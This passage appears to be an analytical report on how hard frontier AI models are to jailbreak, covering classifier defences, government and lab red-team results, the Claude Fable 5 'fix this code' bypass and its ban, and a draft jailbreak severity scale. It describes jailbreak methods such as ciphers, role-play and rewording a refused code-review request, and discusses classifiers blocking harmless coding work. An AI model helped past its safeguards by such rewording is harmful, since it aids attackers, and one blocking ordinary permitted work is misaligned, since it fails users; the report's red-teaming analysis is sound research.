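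Anthropic then opened a public demonstration with eight questions for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers and role-play.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, introduced the successor in January 2026. The original system evaluated replies separately from the conversation, so an attacker could ask for an answer in disguised form. The new classifiers evaluate each reply together with what came before it. To save computing power, a simpler check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The researchers reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and that human testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours.

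In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique called boundary point jailbreaking, which it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier tests, in which people spent a long time looking for jailbreaks, had not ruled out attacks that used a method the testers didn't have.

OpenAI uses a similar two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6. On deliberately difficult test cases, it caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

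### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older one for biological misuse and over 7 hours for the newer one.

The ratio compares the time the expert took to find and exploit a publicly known vulnerability in the older system with the time the expert took to invent a new attack on the newer one. If someone had published the second jailbreak the day before the test, the newer system might also have lasted only minutes.

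The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies widely by type of harm. In one case Davies describes, it took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company has put into its defences. It found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

Recent jailbreaks have not clearly taken longer to find. AISI's universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI reports that before GPT-5.6 launched in July 2026, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked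 to block each reported attack, but AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

AISI's testers could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Giving testers this access follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but ordinary attackers have none of this information, so the testers' times can't be compared directly with those from a test through a normal chat window.

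FAR.AI, a research organization, measures the effort of an attack in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs varied more than a hundredfold. The attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but all failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for those two models below an estimated $14,000, a figure that reflects how far the search went rather than what a jailbreak would cost. AISI, which had better access, had already broken pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI made its last fixes.

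### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same underlying model runs Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this buffer a "safety margin" and says Fable's was much larger than in any earlier launch.

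Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read their report at Anthropic's request, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable open-source programs with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes, using several manual steps.

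Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under US rules, giving a controlled technology to a non-citizen counts as an export even inside the country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

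According to CyberScoop, the government was concerned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. This account comes from The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of other outlets' reporting. It also mentions an unconfirmed report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak.

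Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials the technique was simple, worked with other models and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. When the company later tested this claim, several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws Fable had found. In one case, Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

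Many security professionals sided with the company, and about 100 signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that AI systems had been finding flaws and writing working exploits since the previous year. The developer Simon Willison (2026) called the decision absurd because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. But most of these critics had not seen the evidence. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her.

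The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Users had already complained that the first version was too strict, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

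Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figures support the second prediction. They contradict the first, but the 99% figure covers only the technique in the report. An adaptive attacker would look for other ways to ask, and Anthropic gives no success rate for those.

In *Fable is Back*, the newsletter writer Alberto doubts that any company can now offer a frontier model without such restrictions, because users can only complain about excessive caution, while the government can shut a model down. He quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserves the right to reinstate the controls.

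### When a few words change the right answer

Changing "review the code for security issues" to "fix this code" takes five word edits (two replacements and three deletions). In the small-perturbation model, the original label would still apply after such a small change. The response to the original request was a refusal, so the second reply would count as an error.

But assumption 2, that a small distance guarantees the same correct answer, is exactly what the two sides disagreed about. In early July, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers are supposed to follow:

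| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

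By these rules, fixing simple or known flaws is benign, so Fable was right to do it. Its refusal to review the same code was a false alarm, which Anthropic had accepted would sometimes happen with a wide margin. If the government was right that helping to locate the flaws was dangerous, Fable was right to refuse the review, and its mistake was fixing the code.

Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work doesn't entirely fit its own table, which lists exploit development as something to block. Fable did produce one exploit demonstration. Anthropic's stronger argument is that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration, so blocking it in Fable would have protected nobody.

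A model trained to respond identically to both requests would either refuse to repair programs or agree to search them for weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with handwritten digits, where classifiers trained to ignore small changes also ignored some that changed which digit was shown.

The right answer to a request can change even when its wording doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something valuable. The same output today would add nothing, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The right answer also depends on who owns the code and whether they have authorized the test, and the text of a request may not reveal either.

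### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic blames part of the Fable dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Software companies have long had a common scoring system for ordinary security flaws. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft one for jailbreaks, with four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
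- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

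This last rule would probably have settled the Fable case in Anthropic's favour. The technique was easy to use and, after the press coverage, impossible to keep secret, so it would score highly for ease and discoverability. But if weaker models could produce everything in the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero and the other scores wouldn't count. That result would do little to reassure officials who saw the bypass as a sign that worse ones might follow, because the calculation covers only known techniques. Reviewers could still use their discretion to raise the level.

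The baseline also rises as freely available models improve, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker less of an advantage and its score falls, even if the harm it could do stays the same. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding which weakness a company should fix first, but it is less useful for judging the total risk from all models together.

Mitchell (2026) reported on 4 July, in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, that Anthropic had published the fuller version of its framework within days of Fable's return. The company asked for criticism and opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable. Anthropic still describes the framework as an early draft, so the industry doesn't yet have the common standard it proposed.

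### Is attacker effort a budget?

Effort resembles a perturbation budget in some ways. Testers can fix it in advance, for example at 1,000 hours, and compare two systems under the same limit. It is also a more realistic limit than ε, because real attackers run out of time and money.

The main difference is in what a failed attack shows. Let c* be the least effort that any successful attack requires. If an expert finds a universal jailbreak in 7 hours, c* is at most 7 hours for someone with that expert's skill and access. If a team fails after 3,000 hours, c* could still be 10 minutes, because the team may not have tried an easy method that works. A certificate would also rule out the untried attacks.

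A long unsuccessful test does support a weaker, statistical conclusion. Suppose testers come across universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

With T = 3,000, a rate of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours would produce none only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. The public challenge to Anthropic's classifiers produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which fits this estimate, although Anthropic had revised the system in between. But the calculation assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers, so it doesn't account for a person with a better idea or a program that searches in a new way.

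Effort also depends on what the attacker already knows, whereas the distance between two pictures is the same whoever calculates it. A jailbreak that took its inventor 7 hours takes the next person only as long as copying and pasting. The effort figure therefore applies only until the method leaks, which is why the draft framework scores discoverability separately and why developers want testers to report jailbreaks privately.

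A delay can still be valuable. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can postpone when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. During that time, defenders can repair vulnerable software and governments can prepare. The benefit depends on how quickly they act, which no test of the model can measure.
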